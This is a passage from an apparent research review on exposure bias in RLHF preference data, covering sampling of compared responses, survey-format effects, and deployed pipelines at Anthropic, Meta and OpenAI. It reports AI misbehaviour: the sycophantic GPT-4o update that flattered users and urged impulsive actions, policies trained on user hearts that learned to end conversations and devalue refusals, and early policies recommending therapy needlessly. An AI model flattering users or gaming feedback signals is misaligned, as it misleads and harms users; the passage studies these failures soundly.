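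Adding new responses without new judgements can help. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* describes a reward model trained on English Reddit posts and adapted to unjudged posts in Korean, Thai and Chinese. Adaptation raised its average accuracy from 62.1% to 66.1%, about the same as that of reward models trained on judgements in those languages. The posts in those languages were translations of similar posts, so people's preferences probably carried over well. When a model was trained on short fragments of argument and adapted to long essays, its correlation with the essays' scores rose only from 0.52 to 0.58, compared with 0.86 for training on scored essays.

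### Changing who wrote the responses

Other experiments keep the training method the same and change only where the compared responses come from. Several show an advantage for the policy's own responses. In *Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills* (2025), a 3-billion-parameter Llama model did consistently better when trained on its own responses than on a fixed dataset. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on its own responses roughly matched its best result with the fixed dataset. Training on the fixed dataset improved both models at first and then made them worse, while training on their own responses was more stable.

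*CroCo* (2026) tests whether responses that improve the model that wrote them also improve another model. After preference training on its own responses, aya-3B improved in 11 of 14 settings, and EuroLLM-9B did in 10 of 14. But when EuroLLM-9B was trained on aya-3B's responses, it gained at most 1.7 points and often gained nothing. The paper concludes that which model wrote the responses matters more than their quality, but aya-3B is the smaller model, and its responses may also have been worse.

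Response quality seems to matter in *InCo-DPO* (2025). Mistral-Base, which had no instruction training, improved more with responses from a much stronger 72-billion-parameter model than with its own. Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it, which already had instruction training, did better with their own. The task may matter too. *SIMPLEMIX* (2025) reports that on-policy responses help mostly on tasks with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics, and make little difference on open-ended tasks such as creative writing.

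These studies all used DPO, in which the responses are both evidence about the rater's preferences and the examples from which the policy learns. Mistral-Base may have benefited from having better answers to imitate, even if the comparisons contained little information about what the rater valued. A model may also struggle to imitate text it would rarely write. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) confirms, on 2,000 prompts, that starting policies gave higher probability to their own responses than to those in an existing dataset. Responses from other sources are therefore a plausible way to bring back a neglected style, but overall benchmark scores don't show whether they do.

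The experiments by Feng and colleagues include more detail about what each source changes. The reward and the KL divergence can move separately:

| Source of the responses | Reward, large batches | KL, large batches | Reward, every step | KL, every step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy only | −10.16 | 35.2 | −4.96 | 21.5 |
| Best and worst of eight from the current policy | −10.13 | 32.4 | −5.54 | 12.4 |
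| Current policy and reference policy | −10.51 | 22.9 | −6.42 | 16.5 |
| PILAF | −9.80 | 25.0 | −4.88 | 15.4 |

With large batches, pairing responses from the current policy with responses from the reference policy beat on-policy sampling on the training objective, but only because the policy stayed closer to the reference. The simulated rater gave the policy's responses slightly lower rewards. If the reference responses had revealed a valuable style that the policy underused, rewards should have risen.

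Picking the best and worst of eight responses also reduced the policy's drift more than it raised the reward. That version used the policy's own implicit reward to choose which responses the rater saw, so the rater would never see a response that this reward wrongly ranked in the middle.

### Choosing what the rater sees

Shen and colleagues studied the reward model without training a policy. They generated ten responses to each of 40,000 prompts and compared eight rules for choosing which pairs a simulated rater should judge, using three language models, two datasets and five random seeds. As expected from the consumer model, the rule based on the determinant of the information matrix gave more accurate and more stable reward models for the same number of comparisons.

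One of the less successful rules chose pairs with nearly equal predicted rewards. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) also starts from the intuition that near-ties are the most informative pairs because their outcome is the least certain. But uncertainty alone is not enough to identify informative pairs, because two responses that say the same thing are also nearly tied. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, find a related problem with optimism, which can lead to comparisons that leave the most important uncertainties unresolved.

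Shen and colleagues also let the rater compare responses to different prompts, which usually made learning even faster. This could help with learning about traits that responses to the same prompt usually share. If a policy always uses lists for recipes and never for letters, the rater's opinion of lists can affect her choice between a recipe and a letter, but not between two recipes. Differences between the prompts would also affect her choice, though. A simulated rater can score each response separately, but a person may find it hard to say whether a good recipe is better than a good letter.

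Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, combined the choice of pairs with policy training. They used a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and a simulated rater based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro, and compared four versions of RLHF:

- offline, with all responses from the initial policy
- periodic, with a new policy writing the responses after every 25,600 comparisons
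- online, with updates after every 64 comparisons and a random pair from 16 on-policy responses
- information-directed, which is like online but shows the rater the most informative pair of the 16

The information-directed version matched the offline version with fewer than 20,000 comparisons instead of 200,000. Asghari and colleagues extended the two curves and project that the information-directed version with one million comparisons would match the offline version with one billion.

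Some of this advantage comes from how the policy was trained rather than from which responses the rater saw. The online versions trained the policy on the highest- and lowest-scoring of its 16 responses. They also added a small positive amount to each training signal, which prevented a collapse in performance that the researchers had seen in earlier online methods. The offline version did neither. Comparing the online and information-directed versions is a fairer test of sampling because they differ mainly in how they choose the rater's pair. The more informative pairs brought a substantial gain in this comparison too.

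To find those pairs, Asghari and colleagues added 100 small networks to the reward model and chose the two responses for which the networks' predictions of the comparison differed most. When the task was to label a comment's sentiment, this rule favoured the pair "positive" and "Neutral". The least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." In 2017, Christiano and colleagues found that a similar rule made performance worse on some tasks.

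In the two-style example with β at 0.1, about 1 in 10 sets of 16 responses would include at least one in style B. If the networks disagreed most about the value of B, the rater would compare the two styles nearly eight times as often as with random pairs. At β = 0.05, only about 1 set in 1,400 would include a response in style B.

The way a policy generates text can make this worse. Asghari and colleagues let the policy choose only among the five most probable tokens (words or parts of words) at each step. If every clarifying question started with a token outside those five, the policy would never ask one, regardless of what the KL penalty guaranteed in theory. Wolf and colleagues used only the most probable tokens that together made up 90% of the probability. A developer could include a few responses from an older policy among the 16, or sample some without these limits, but none of the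 four versions did either.

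## Experiments with human raters on what a candidate set can reveal

Human raters can choose only among the responses they see, and survey researchers have measured how this kind of limit changes people's answers. *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses* (Kalton and Schuman, 1982) describes an experiment that asked people what they most want from a job. Some respondents picked from a card with five options, and 59.1% of them chose important work that gives a feeling of accomplishment. Among those who answered in their own words, only 21.3% gave a comparable answer, and nearly 60% named something that was not on the card, such as pleasant work or good conditions.

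The order of the options changed too. On the card, more respondents chose chances for advancement (17.2%) than high income (12.4%). In the open answers, income kept almost the same share, but advancement fell to 1.8%. It's unclear which format is more accurate, because answers to an open question also depend on what comes to mind, and Kalton and Schuman mention indirect evidence that a well-made list is sometimes more valid.

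Letting people go beyond the list may not help much. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* describes a poll on the issue that mattered most to voters in the 2008 US presidential election. When the economy was one of five listed options, 58% chose it, but only 35% named it when they had to answer in their own words. People who heard the list were free to name an issue that wasn't on it, but only 8% did, compared with 43% of those who answered in their own words.

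An extra option can also change the balance between the others. Under the multinomial logit model, a new option takes support from the existing ones in proportion to their shares. In experiments by Presser and Schuman, a neutral option drew roughly proportionally from supporters and opponents, leaving the balance between them unchanged. In two of three similar experiments by Kalton and others, the balance changed.

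### Fifteen thousand people and 21 models

In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) investigated the same problem in preference data for language models. They surveyed 15,000 people, with a nationally representative sample of 3,000 from each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with writing, and chose one of four short responses to each.

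For 70% of the prompts, the responses varied along one of two dimensions that Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One dimension runs from traditional values, such as religion and respect for authority, to secular-rational values, such as reason and openness to social change. The other runs from survival values, such as economic and physical security, to self-expression values, such as tolerance and a say in decisions. Of the four responses to each of these prompts, two represented opposite ends of a dimension, one took a balanced position, and one was an ordinary answer from Llama-3.3-70B.

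A traditional or survival choice counted as 0, a balanced one as 0.5, and a secular-rational or self-expression one as 1. Each person's score on a dimension was the average of their choices. The researchers then had 21 language models answer the same prompts and used GPT-4o to judge which way each answer leaned. GPT-4o was right 80–91% of the time on the responses written for the survey.

People's scores varied widely around the middle in all five countries, while nearly all the models' English answers leaned towards secular-rational and self-expression values. Zhang and colleagues found that only 41% of the human scores were at or above the lowest model score on both dimensions. The models' answers in French, Italian and Portuguese leaned the same way, but less strongly. In Hindi, some models' answers moved towards traditional and survival values.

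The 41% excludes every choice of the ordinary Llama answer, which people picked 61% of the time in the United States, 35% in India, and at rates in between in the other countries. Zhang and colleagues excluded these choices because the Llama answer usually leaned the same way as one of the other three, which gave that side two of the four options. But the exclusion also removes many choices of the kind of answer models normally give. Including them shifts people's scores towards self-expression, though a substantial group in every country still leans towards survival values.

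Each person's score also depends on only a few choices. About 14 of the 20 prompts concerned these two dimensions, or seven each if evenly split. Without the Llama choices, the average American had fewer than three choices left per dimension. Someone who made three choices at random would score below 0.2 or above 0.8 about 30% of the time, so chance accounts for some of the spread. The 41% is therefore a rough figure, but the survey is still good evidence that models lean one way and many people do not.

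### What four responses contain

Zhang and colleagues tested what raters would normally have to choose from by generating sets of four responses and checking whether at least one expressed a given value. With ordinary sampling, in which the model writes each response independently, an average of 15% of sets contained a traditional response and 30% a survival response. When the researchers instead asked each model to write four responses at once that "represent diverse values", without saying which values, the averages rose to 60% and 53%. They call the second method negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of response makes another of the same kind less likely.

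If all prompts were alike, a 15% chance of a traditional response in a set of four would mean each response had a 4% chance of being traditional. Only about 1 random pair in 13 would then compare a traditional response with another kind, and a developer would need about 23 independent samples per prompt to reach 60% coverage. Prompts differ, however, and those that almost never produce a traditional response would need many more samples.

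If 21 models each give a traditional answer 4% of the time, four answers from four different models are no more likely to include one than four from a single model. A model that writes all four answers together has the earlier ones in its context, so it can make the next one different. The higher coverage from this method shows that models can write traditional answers but seldom do so by default. Unlike the optimal-design sampler, writing the answers together doesn't require a list of possible responses.

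Raising the temperature, which makes a model's choice of each token more random, did not reliably increase coverage either. Random word choices can change a reply's phrasing without changing its attitude. When a user wrote that they were procrastinating and wanted to chat, GPT-4o's four ordinary replies all began with "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind. When it wrote four replies together, one suggested working for just five minutes, and another defended slowing down and enjoying a conversation.

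Models also resemble each other in ways that have little to do with values. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave open-ended requests from real users to more than 70 models. They compared the responses using embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. In 79% of cases, a model's 50 responses to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8, where 1 means identical. Average similarity between different models' responses ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, and two Qwen models produced the same nine-word motto.

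Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that these figures lack a good baseline. The only baseline Jiang and colleagues gave was the similarity of responses to unrelated requests, about 0.1 to 0.2. Schaeffer and colleagues found that responses to the same request typically score about 0.7 even when they express different ideas, and that 20–32% of such pairs exceed 0.8. Pairs in the original data exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so a smaller effect remains. It is still unknown whether people would give more varied answers. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers but suspected that language models had written most of them.

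The share of the most common idea matters more for a candidate set than average similarity. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 85% of the responses that gave a single metaphor used a river. Four independent responses from that pool would all be river metaphors about half the time. A rater could then pick the best one but couldn't show that she would have preferred a different idea. Across 12 topics, asking for originality reduced the share of the most common idea from 48% to about 35% of classifiable responses, but it did not clearly increase the number of different ideas.

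### Training with and without contrast

Zhang and colleagues next tested whether the missing contrast affects training. They used prompts from PRISM, a dataset of conversations about values, with responses from three sources: one Llama model sampled independently, the 21 models in the original dataset, and the same Llama model with negatively correlated sampling. A GPT-4o judge, not a human rater, chose the response in each set that best expressed a target value. On 120 pairs the researchers labelled by hand, the judge was about 86% accurate on the traditional dimension and 78% on the survival dimension.

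They trained Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters in four ways: putting ten chosen responses in the prompt as examples, fine-tuning the model to imitate chosen responses, DPO, and GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. The same judge then compared each trained model's answers with the original model's. A win rate of 50% means training made no difference. The table shows the results for the smaller model trained with DPO.

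| Target value | One model, independent | 21 models, independent | One model, negatively correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 48.9% | 56.3% | 81.2% |
| Survival | 50.9% | 61.6% | 80.8% |
| Secular-rational | 52.8% | 52.7% | 70.1% |
| Self-expression | 67.6% | 63.2% | 95.8% |

Negatively correlated sampling had the highest win rate in 31 of the 32 combinations of value, method and model. The exception was the smaller model when given examples of survival values in its prompt. Some gains were small; with GRPO, for example, the larger model's win rate was only 54.6% for secular-rational values.

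Candidate sets with more contrast also helped the models learn secular-rational and self-expression values, which their ordinary responses already favoured. When all four candidates express a value equally, comparing them can't show whether raters prefer it, just as with lists that appear in every response.

The GRPO results also suggest a problem with the policy. In GRPO, the model writes new responses throughout training, and the judge scores each one against a candidate from the dataset. The judge's preferences were therefore always available, but GRPO, like PPO, can reinforce only what the policy writes. Many of the comparisons are unequal because Zhang and colleagues often had to use a stronger KL penalty with independently sampled data to keep some models from collapsing into refusals. For traditional values, though, the penalty was the same for both Llama datasets. The smaller model's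 win rate was 51.2% with independent samples and 82.7% with negatively correlated ones, and the larger model's was 61.6% and 79.4%.

None of these experiments involved training a separate reward model, and some of the gains may come from better examples to imitate. A more direct test would be to train a reward model on each dataset and compare the models' scores on the same new pairs.

### Reward models and human ratings

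Jiang and colleagues tested six highly ranked, separate reward models against average human judgements. They collected 31,250 judgements, with 25 people rating each response or comparing each pair. The reward models agreed less with people when the responses were similar in quality and when people disagreed about them. Jiang and colleagues suspect that training data contain too few such cases. If so, a policy whose responses become more alike during training would become harder for the reward model to judge.

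Some of the drop would occur even if the reward models were equally accurate on every response. Suppose that true quality and a reward model's errors each have a standard deviation of 1. The model's scores then have a correlation of 0.71 with quality. Among responses whose quality has half the standard deviation, errors of the same size reduce the correlation to 0.45. To find exposure bias, researchers would have to compare a reward model's errors on styles that were common in its training data with its errors on rare ones.

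Reward models can also be inaccurate because people disagree. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) reports that small reward models trained on human ratings of personalised responses reached a rank correlation of only about 0.3 with those ratings. The annotators agreed only moderately with one another, which limits how closely any single score could match their ratings.

Sometimes the raters lack the information they need. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), the same annotators labelled three similar sets of response pairs. For one set, they saw only the conversation and the two responses, and their labels improved a reward model's benchmark score by 0.4 points. For another, they could also use search engines and advanced language models, and the gain was 3.2 points. Since the pairs were similar, most of the difference probably came from better judgements.

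### When a correct reward model makes a style rare

Zhang and colleagues studied preferences that differ between groups of people, rather than a reward model's errors in estimating a single preference. In one of their examples, a user is struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that affirms their faith, and others would want a secular one. Suppose 40% prefer the religious reply, and the reference policy writes both kinds equally often. A reward model that has learned this split perfectly would score the religious reply 0.41 lower. At β = 0.1, the exact solution would reduce the religious reply's share from 50% to 1.7%.

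A style's rarity alone therefore does not show exposure bias, because the reward model made no mistake here. But a developer who later wanted to serve the 40% would find both kinds of reply in only about 1 in 30 on-policy pairs.

For that purpose, Zhang and colleagues built *Community Alignment*, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. In the first turn of each conversation, participants chose among three responses that Llama had written together and one ordinary response. In later turns, Llama wrote all four together. At least ten people chose a response to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how preferences differ on the same prompt. Zhang and colleagues expect future work with the dataset to provide the most meaningful test of their sampling method.

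Human writing can also provide contrast. *CommunityBench* (2026) builds its answer sets from Reddit comments chosen to differ in meaning, emotional tone and popularity. These comments can include answers that models seldom write, although Reddit users have their own habits.

### A closed-loop version of the study

Zhang and colleagues show that little can be learned from a batch without contrast. The models in their survey had already been released, and nobody retrained them on the results and sampled again, so the study does not show whether the next batch would be better or worse. They leave the collection of preferences during training to future work.

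A closed-loop study could start with a reward model that has a known error, such as scoring clarifying questions 0.5 too low. To know the size of the error, the researchers would first ask people to judge a fixed set of pairs with many clarifying questions. They would then run several rounds of sampling, human comparison and retraining, with four sources of responses:

- both from the current policy
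- one from the current policy and one from the reference policy
- a negatively correlated set from the current policy
- both from the reference policy, with new samples each round

Each version would need the same number of comparisons per round and raters from the same pool. After every round, the researchers would test the reward model on the fixed set, since the policy's latest responses might no longer contain clarifying questions. They would repeat the experiment with a reward model that scores these questions too high, to see whether raters correct that error faster. Training a fresh copy of the reference policy with each final reward model would help distinguish errors in the reward model from a loss of variety in the policy.

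With 1,000 comparisons per round, four rounds and both kinds of error, the study would need 32,000 human comparisons. Running it with three random seeds would take 96,000, fewer than half the number in *Community Alignment*.

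## Evidence from deployed training pipelines and user feedback

Companies that build AI assistants have collected human comparisons in repeated rounds since at least 2022, but without the controls needed to test whether reward models inherit exposure bias. Their reports describe where the compared responses came from and sometimes what problems arose.

### Weekly comparisons at Anthropic

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe how Anthropic trained an early assistant. Crowdworkers, people hired online for small tasks, chatted with the model, saw two possible replies at each turn and chose the more helpful one. In separate "red-teaming" conversations they tried to provoke harmful replies. The replies came from three successive sources:

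| Source of the replies | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-teaming comparisons | Final reward model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 44,000 | 42,000 | 74% |
| Initial model, best of several samples (usually 16) | 52,000 | 2,000 | 70% |
| RLHF policies, updated about weekly | 22,000 | None | 67% |

Anthropic added the third source because of a calibration problem. The reward model's scores predicted people's choices well over most of their range, but as training pushed the policy towards higher scores, crowdworkers preferred its replies less often than predicted. Bai and colleagues attributed this to a shortage of comparisons between high-scoring replies. So they trained the best policy they could, collected comparisons of its replies, added these to the earlier ones, and trained a new reward model and policy. They repeated this for about five weeks.

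One experiment tested whether the new comparisons helped by training two policies with the same settings on about 44,000 comparisons each. The first used only comparisons from the initial model, and the second about 15,000 from each source. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. Because people both supplied the comparisons and judged the results, this is more direct evidence than experiments with simulated raters. However, the second dataset contained more varied replies as well as better ones, so the experiment can't show how much the latest policies' own replies contributed. The crowdworkers also probably got better at the task over time, which would favour the later comparisons.

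Bai and colleagues worried that RLHF would make the policy's replies less varied and so limit what crowdworkers could compare. As a partial remedy, they collected replies from several versions of the policy at once, taken from different stages of training.

One failure in the paper looks like exposure bias. In the red-teaming conversations, crowdworkers chose the *more harmful* of two replies. For a single pair, this reveals as much as choosing the less harmful one. But the conversation then continued from the chosen reply, so later turns drifted towards worse behaviour. The crowdworkers' instructions, rather than the policy's training, narrowed what they saw next. The data contained little guidance on skilful replies, such as explaining why a request is harmful and trying to talk the user out of it. Early policies learned a cruder kind of safety, and many recommended therapy whenever a user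 expressed any displeasure. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly solved this.

In another test, the reward model strongly preferred a fluent but subtly wrong explanation of how US presidential elections work to an admission of ignorance. Anthropic's researchers had written the wrong answer themselves, and Bai and colleagues suggest that the reward model misjudged it because the training data contained only model-written replies. But the model may also have learned to prefer such answers from the crowdworkers' choices, since they rarely checked facts and often chose replies with web links that didn't work.

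### Llama 2 and the lost rhymes

Meta also collected comparisons weekly, and *Llama 2* (2023), its paper on a family of chat models, reports more than 1.4 million of them. Annotators wrote a prompt and chose between responses from two versions of the model, sampled at different temperatures for variety. Before each new round of policy training, Meta gathered comparisons using the latest version, because a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly on kinds of response it has not seen. Meta also kept public datasets with responses from other sources for training the reward model. It saw no harm from them and thought they might make the reward model harder to exploit.

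The report also shows that similar responses are hard to learn from. Meta's helpfulness reward model matched annotators' choices 80.7% of the time when they thought one response was significantly better, but only 54.7% of the time when they thought the difference was negligible or were unsure. As a policy's responses converge, more of its pairs will differ negligibly or leave annotators unsure.

The third version of Meta's chat model was worse than its predecessors at writing poems that rhyme. Meta was then training the policy by rejection sampling, in which the model wrote several answers to each prompt, the reward model picked the best, and Meta fine-tuned the policy on those. The answers used to train the third version all came from the second. Meta later added the best answers from every earlier version and says this solved the problem.

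This regression concerns the policy rather than the reward model. Meta fixed it by changing the policy's training examples, and does not report that the reward model had started to misjudge rhymes. *Llama 2* suggests a link to forgetting, in which a neural network loses old skills while it learns new ones. The evidence is also informal, since the researchers noticed the decline by reading the model's output and give no figures for the loss or recovery.

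It could still have become a problem for the reward model if good rhymes had grown as rare in the comparisons as the neglected clarifying questions were.

### Who writes and judges the responses now

More recent open models rely much less on human raters. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) lists 18 outside models, from the small SmolLM2 to GPT-4o, whose responses went into the preference data for OLMo 2, a model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. The developers added responses from OLMo 2's own earlier checkpoints and used a language model to judge the responses. A further training stage rewarded answers that a program could check.

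For the next generation, the developers first tried to improve this data by using stronger models to write the responses. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), this brought no gain, probably because both responses in a pair were now so good that they hardly differed. Results improved when the developers made sure the two responses differed in quality, and improved further when they added pairs that no one had judged.

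*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) explains how such unjudged pairs work. A larger and a smaller model answer the same prompt, and the developers label the larger model's answer as better. In the experiments, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model supplied the preferred answers and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model the rejected ones. Having GPT-4o judge the same answers gave similar results on most benchmarks. On another model, the method did as well as the OLMo 2 preference data.

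The policy writes neither answer in the size-based pairs, so its habits can't limit what they contain. But the pairs can only teach what distinguishes larger models from smaller ones. If both models ask clarifying questions equally often, the labels contain no information about whether people want such questions. The labels can also teach accidental differences, such as length. Before filtering, the preferred answer was at least 564 tokens longer than the other in a fifth of the size-based pairs for Olmo 3, and at least 538 tokens longer in a fifth of the GPT-judged pairs.

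Training on responses from just two models may also limit what a policy learns. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026), a small Qwen model gained an average of 3.2 points across seven benchmarks when trained on a dataset that mixed responses from many models. Five datasets that each used a single pair of models gave gains of 0.2 to 1.3 points. This suggests that variety among the models matters, although benchmarks of mathematics, coding and general knowledge are a poor guide to what people prefer.

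OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes ChatGPT's training in more general terms. It says the company first trains a model on ideal responses written by people or existing models. The model then writes its own responses, and training favours those that score well on a variety of reward signals. The paper doesn't give the weights of these signals, the shares of human, AI and automatic feedback, or the models that wrote the responses used for each signal. Without these details, outsiders can't calculate how often a neglected style still reaches a rater.

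### Reactions to a single reply

Ordinary users resemble the consumer in the economic model more closely than paid raters do. They usually see one reply rather than choosing from a set, and they rarely rate it. The company learns much less from each reply than the consumer learns from each meal, because she always knows how much she enjoyed it.

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict which replies from Meta's assistant would receive a heart reaction from users. Only about one reply in 1,000 received a heart. They trained the model on a million replies and labelled every reply without a heart as negative. This treats the absence of a heart as evidence of dislike, an assumption that comparisons between replies avoid.

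Across ten versions of the assistant, the reward model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the rate at which users gave hearts. Han and colleagues then trained three policies, with a weight of 0.7 on the reward for helpfulness and 0.3 on the reward for safety, both learned from expert annotators' comparisons. They varied only the weight on hearts, and tested each policy on at least a million prompts from real users.

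| Weight on hearts | Change in heart rate | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often give a heart as they leave a conversation, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The policies learned to end conversations, sometimes inappropriately, and one replied to a greeting by saying it had been nice to chat. The reward model also undervalued justified refusals, which users seldom reward, and filtering the training data barely helped.

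Both policies trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the one trained without them. Too little exposure probably didn't cause this drop, although it resembles the example of the neglected clarifying question. The original assistant asked follow-up questions fairly often, so users had plenty of chances to reward them, but they put hearts on closing remarks instead. Han and colleagues do not report a second round of training. Retraining the reward model on the new policies' replies would have given it only about half as many questions to learn from, and exposure bias could then have made the error harder to correct.

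Users also give feedback in words. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) finds that most negative feedback in conversations follows an unsatisfying answer, so it contains information about quality. Training on that feedback improved results on MTBench, a chat benchmark, but not on a harder one.

### Correcting for who responds

Exposure bias can arise when a company decides which reply a user sees. Selection bias can arise when the user then decides whether to react, because the people who react differ from those who don't. Two papers from 2026 propose corrections for selection bias.

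Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, consider signals such as copying a response. Suppose users are satisfied with 80% of both factual answers and casual replies, but of the responses they like, they copy half of the factual answers and only 2% of the casual replies. The overall copying rates are then 40% and 1.6%, so a reward model that used copying to measure quality would rate factual answers 25 times as highly.

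The standard correction, inverse propensity weighting, divides each copy by the chance that a satisfied user would have made it, so it requires knowing that chance for each kind of response. With chances of 50% for factual answers and 2% for casual replies, a copied factual answer counts twice and a copied casual reply 50 times, which brings the estimated satisfaction rate for both back to 80%.

Wang and colleagues instead estimate two probabilities for each response: s, that the user was satisfied, and a, that the user would act on being satisfied. If the user did not copy the response, the probability that she was satisfied anyway is

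s(1 − a) / (1 − s × a)

In the example, this probability is 67% for an uncopied factual answer and 80% for an uncopied casual reply. Their method trains the reward model on these probabilities instead of labelling all uncopied responses as bad, and updates both estimates throughout training.

They tested it on three public datasets by hiding the true labels and simulating copies. The table shows R², the share of the variation in the true labels that each reward model explained.

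| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat uncopied responses as bad | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Inverse propensity weighting | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.59 |
| Best of the other existing methods | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.75 |
| New method | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

The paper proves that the method is unbiased if its estimated probabilities are correct, but that is a strong assumption. Copying data reveal only the product of the share of answers users like and the share of those they copy. A 40% copying rate could mean that users like 80% of answers and copy half of those, or that they like half and copy 80% of those. Telling these cases apart requires information beyond the copying data. In addition, a user's chance of acting in the simulation depended on whether she was satisfied but not on whether the response was factual or casual, so the simulation did not test the method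 on the difference that motivates it.

*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) has the more modest aim of estimating what share of an assistant's answers are good from its thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Suppose 1,000 users ask about the same topic and 100 of them rate the answer, half up and half down. Half the answers may have been good, with all users equally likely to rate them. Or 80% may have been good, with dissatisfied users four times as likely to leave a rating. Both explanations predict the same ratings, so collecting more of them would not show which is right.

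The paper's solution is to add outside knowledge about how users behave. It assumes that roughly 7% of satisfied users leave a rating and that dissatisfied users are about 2.5 times as likely to, with wide margins of error for both figures. Morandi and Viswanathan tested this on 10,232 answers with simulated ratings. They treated GPT-4's scores as the truth, and by those scores 62.5% of the answers were good. In the main test, where dissatisfied users could be up to ten times as likely to respond, the raw ratings gave an estimate of 26.2%, weighting by each topic's response rate gave 37.9%, and the new method gave 54.8% (95% interval 37.6% to 72.0%).

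| How much likelier dissatisfied users were to respond | Error of raw ratings | Error of the new method |
|---|---|---|
| Equally likely | 2.5 points | 12.5 points |
| Up to 3 times | 18.0 points | 4.4 points |
| Up to 10 times | 36.3 points | 7.7 points |
| Up to 30 times | 43.0 points | 12.9 points |

The correction made the estimate worse when both groups were equally likely to respond, because it adjusted for a bias that wasn't there. To set the two figures from its own records, a company must also guess the average quality of its answers, which is what it is trying to find out. Morandi and Viswanathan argue that even a poor guess would be accurate enough.

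### Replies that nobody saw

Both methods correct for which users respond, but not for which replies the company showed them. Morandi and Viswanathan estimate the average quality of the answers an assistant gave. Wang and colleagues try to recover the reward model they would get if they could train it on users' satisfaction with every response in the log, which contains only responses the policy wrote.

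A developer could also try to correct for exposure by dividing each reaction by the probability that the user saw that kind of reply. But this has the same limit as reweighting old comparisons. If the policy never produced a clarifying question, that probability is zero and there are no reactions to reweight.

Weighting works on average for replies that are rare but not absent. The difficulty is collecting enough reactions to them. In the two-style example at β = 0.05, about 45 replies per million are in the underrated style B. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week in April 2025. If each of them received one reply a week from such a policy, about 23,000 would see style B. At one reaction per 1,000 replies, style B would get about 23 reactions a week, enough to show within a few weeks whether people like it much more or less than style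 A. At the same rates, a product with 100,000 users would get about one reaction to style B every four years.

With a very large user base, learning that would otherwise be blocked in practice can therefore still happen, but slowly. A smaller company could send a small, known share of prompts to an older or more varied policy, though some users would get worse replies.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April and began to reverse it on 28 April.

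The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and says that user feedback can favour agreeable replies. In its first account, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. It does not quantify the ratings' contribution in either account, and it thinks that changes to the model's memory and training data may also have contributed.

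OpenAI's release of a sycophantic update is good evidence that users' approval can be misleading. OpenAI first tried the update on a small number of users, and measures such as ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage suggested that they liked it. These users had seen the sycophantic replies, so a lack of exposure can't explain their approval. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and gave more weight to the users' response.

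The episode is much weaker evidence about exposure bias. OpenAI has not said whether candid replies had become rare among the replies users rated. The problem also appeared as soon as OpenAI added the new signal, before ratings of the updated model could influence a later one. OpenAI describes user ratings as a normal part of training, so earlier models may have learned from them too, but a feedback loop is not needed to explain the episode.

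OpenAI's experience with sycophantic replies fits the prediction that overrated behaviour is easier to correct than underrated behaviour. Once the replies were widespread, OpenAI recognised the problem from two days of early usage data and feedback. Even then, employees corrected it by reconsidering what the feedback meant and restoring an older model, not by retraining on new ratings. An update that removed something useful would have given users less to complain about. When Meta's policies asked half as many follow-up questions, users gave more heart reactions.

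## How raters differ from consumers

Paid raters can sometimes tell a company which reply they would have preferred instead, but users who react to a single reply can't. In the consumer model, the same person tries a bundle of goods and learns from it, so she never knows more about her tastes than her experience has taught her. In RLHF, a rater judges the responses and a separate reward model learns from the judgements. A rater who reads two long guesses at a vague request may already know that she wanted a clarifying question, but she can't convey that by choosing between them.

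A rater who can only say how much better one response is than another can't tell the reward model about a missing response. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta's annotators chose among four strengths of preference, from "marginally better" to "significantly better". That makes eight possible answers instead of two, but all eight compare the same two responses.

### Prompts and rejections

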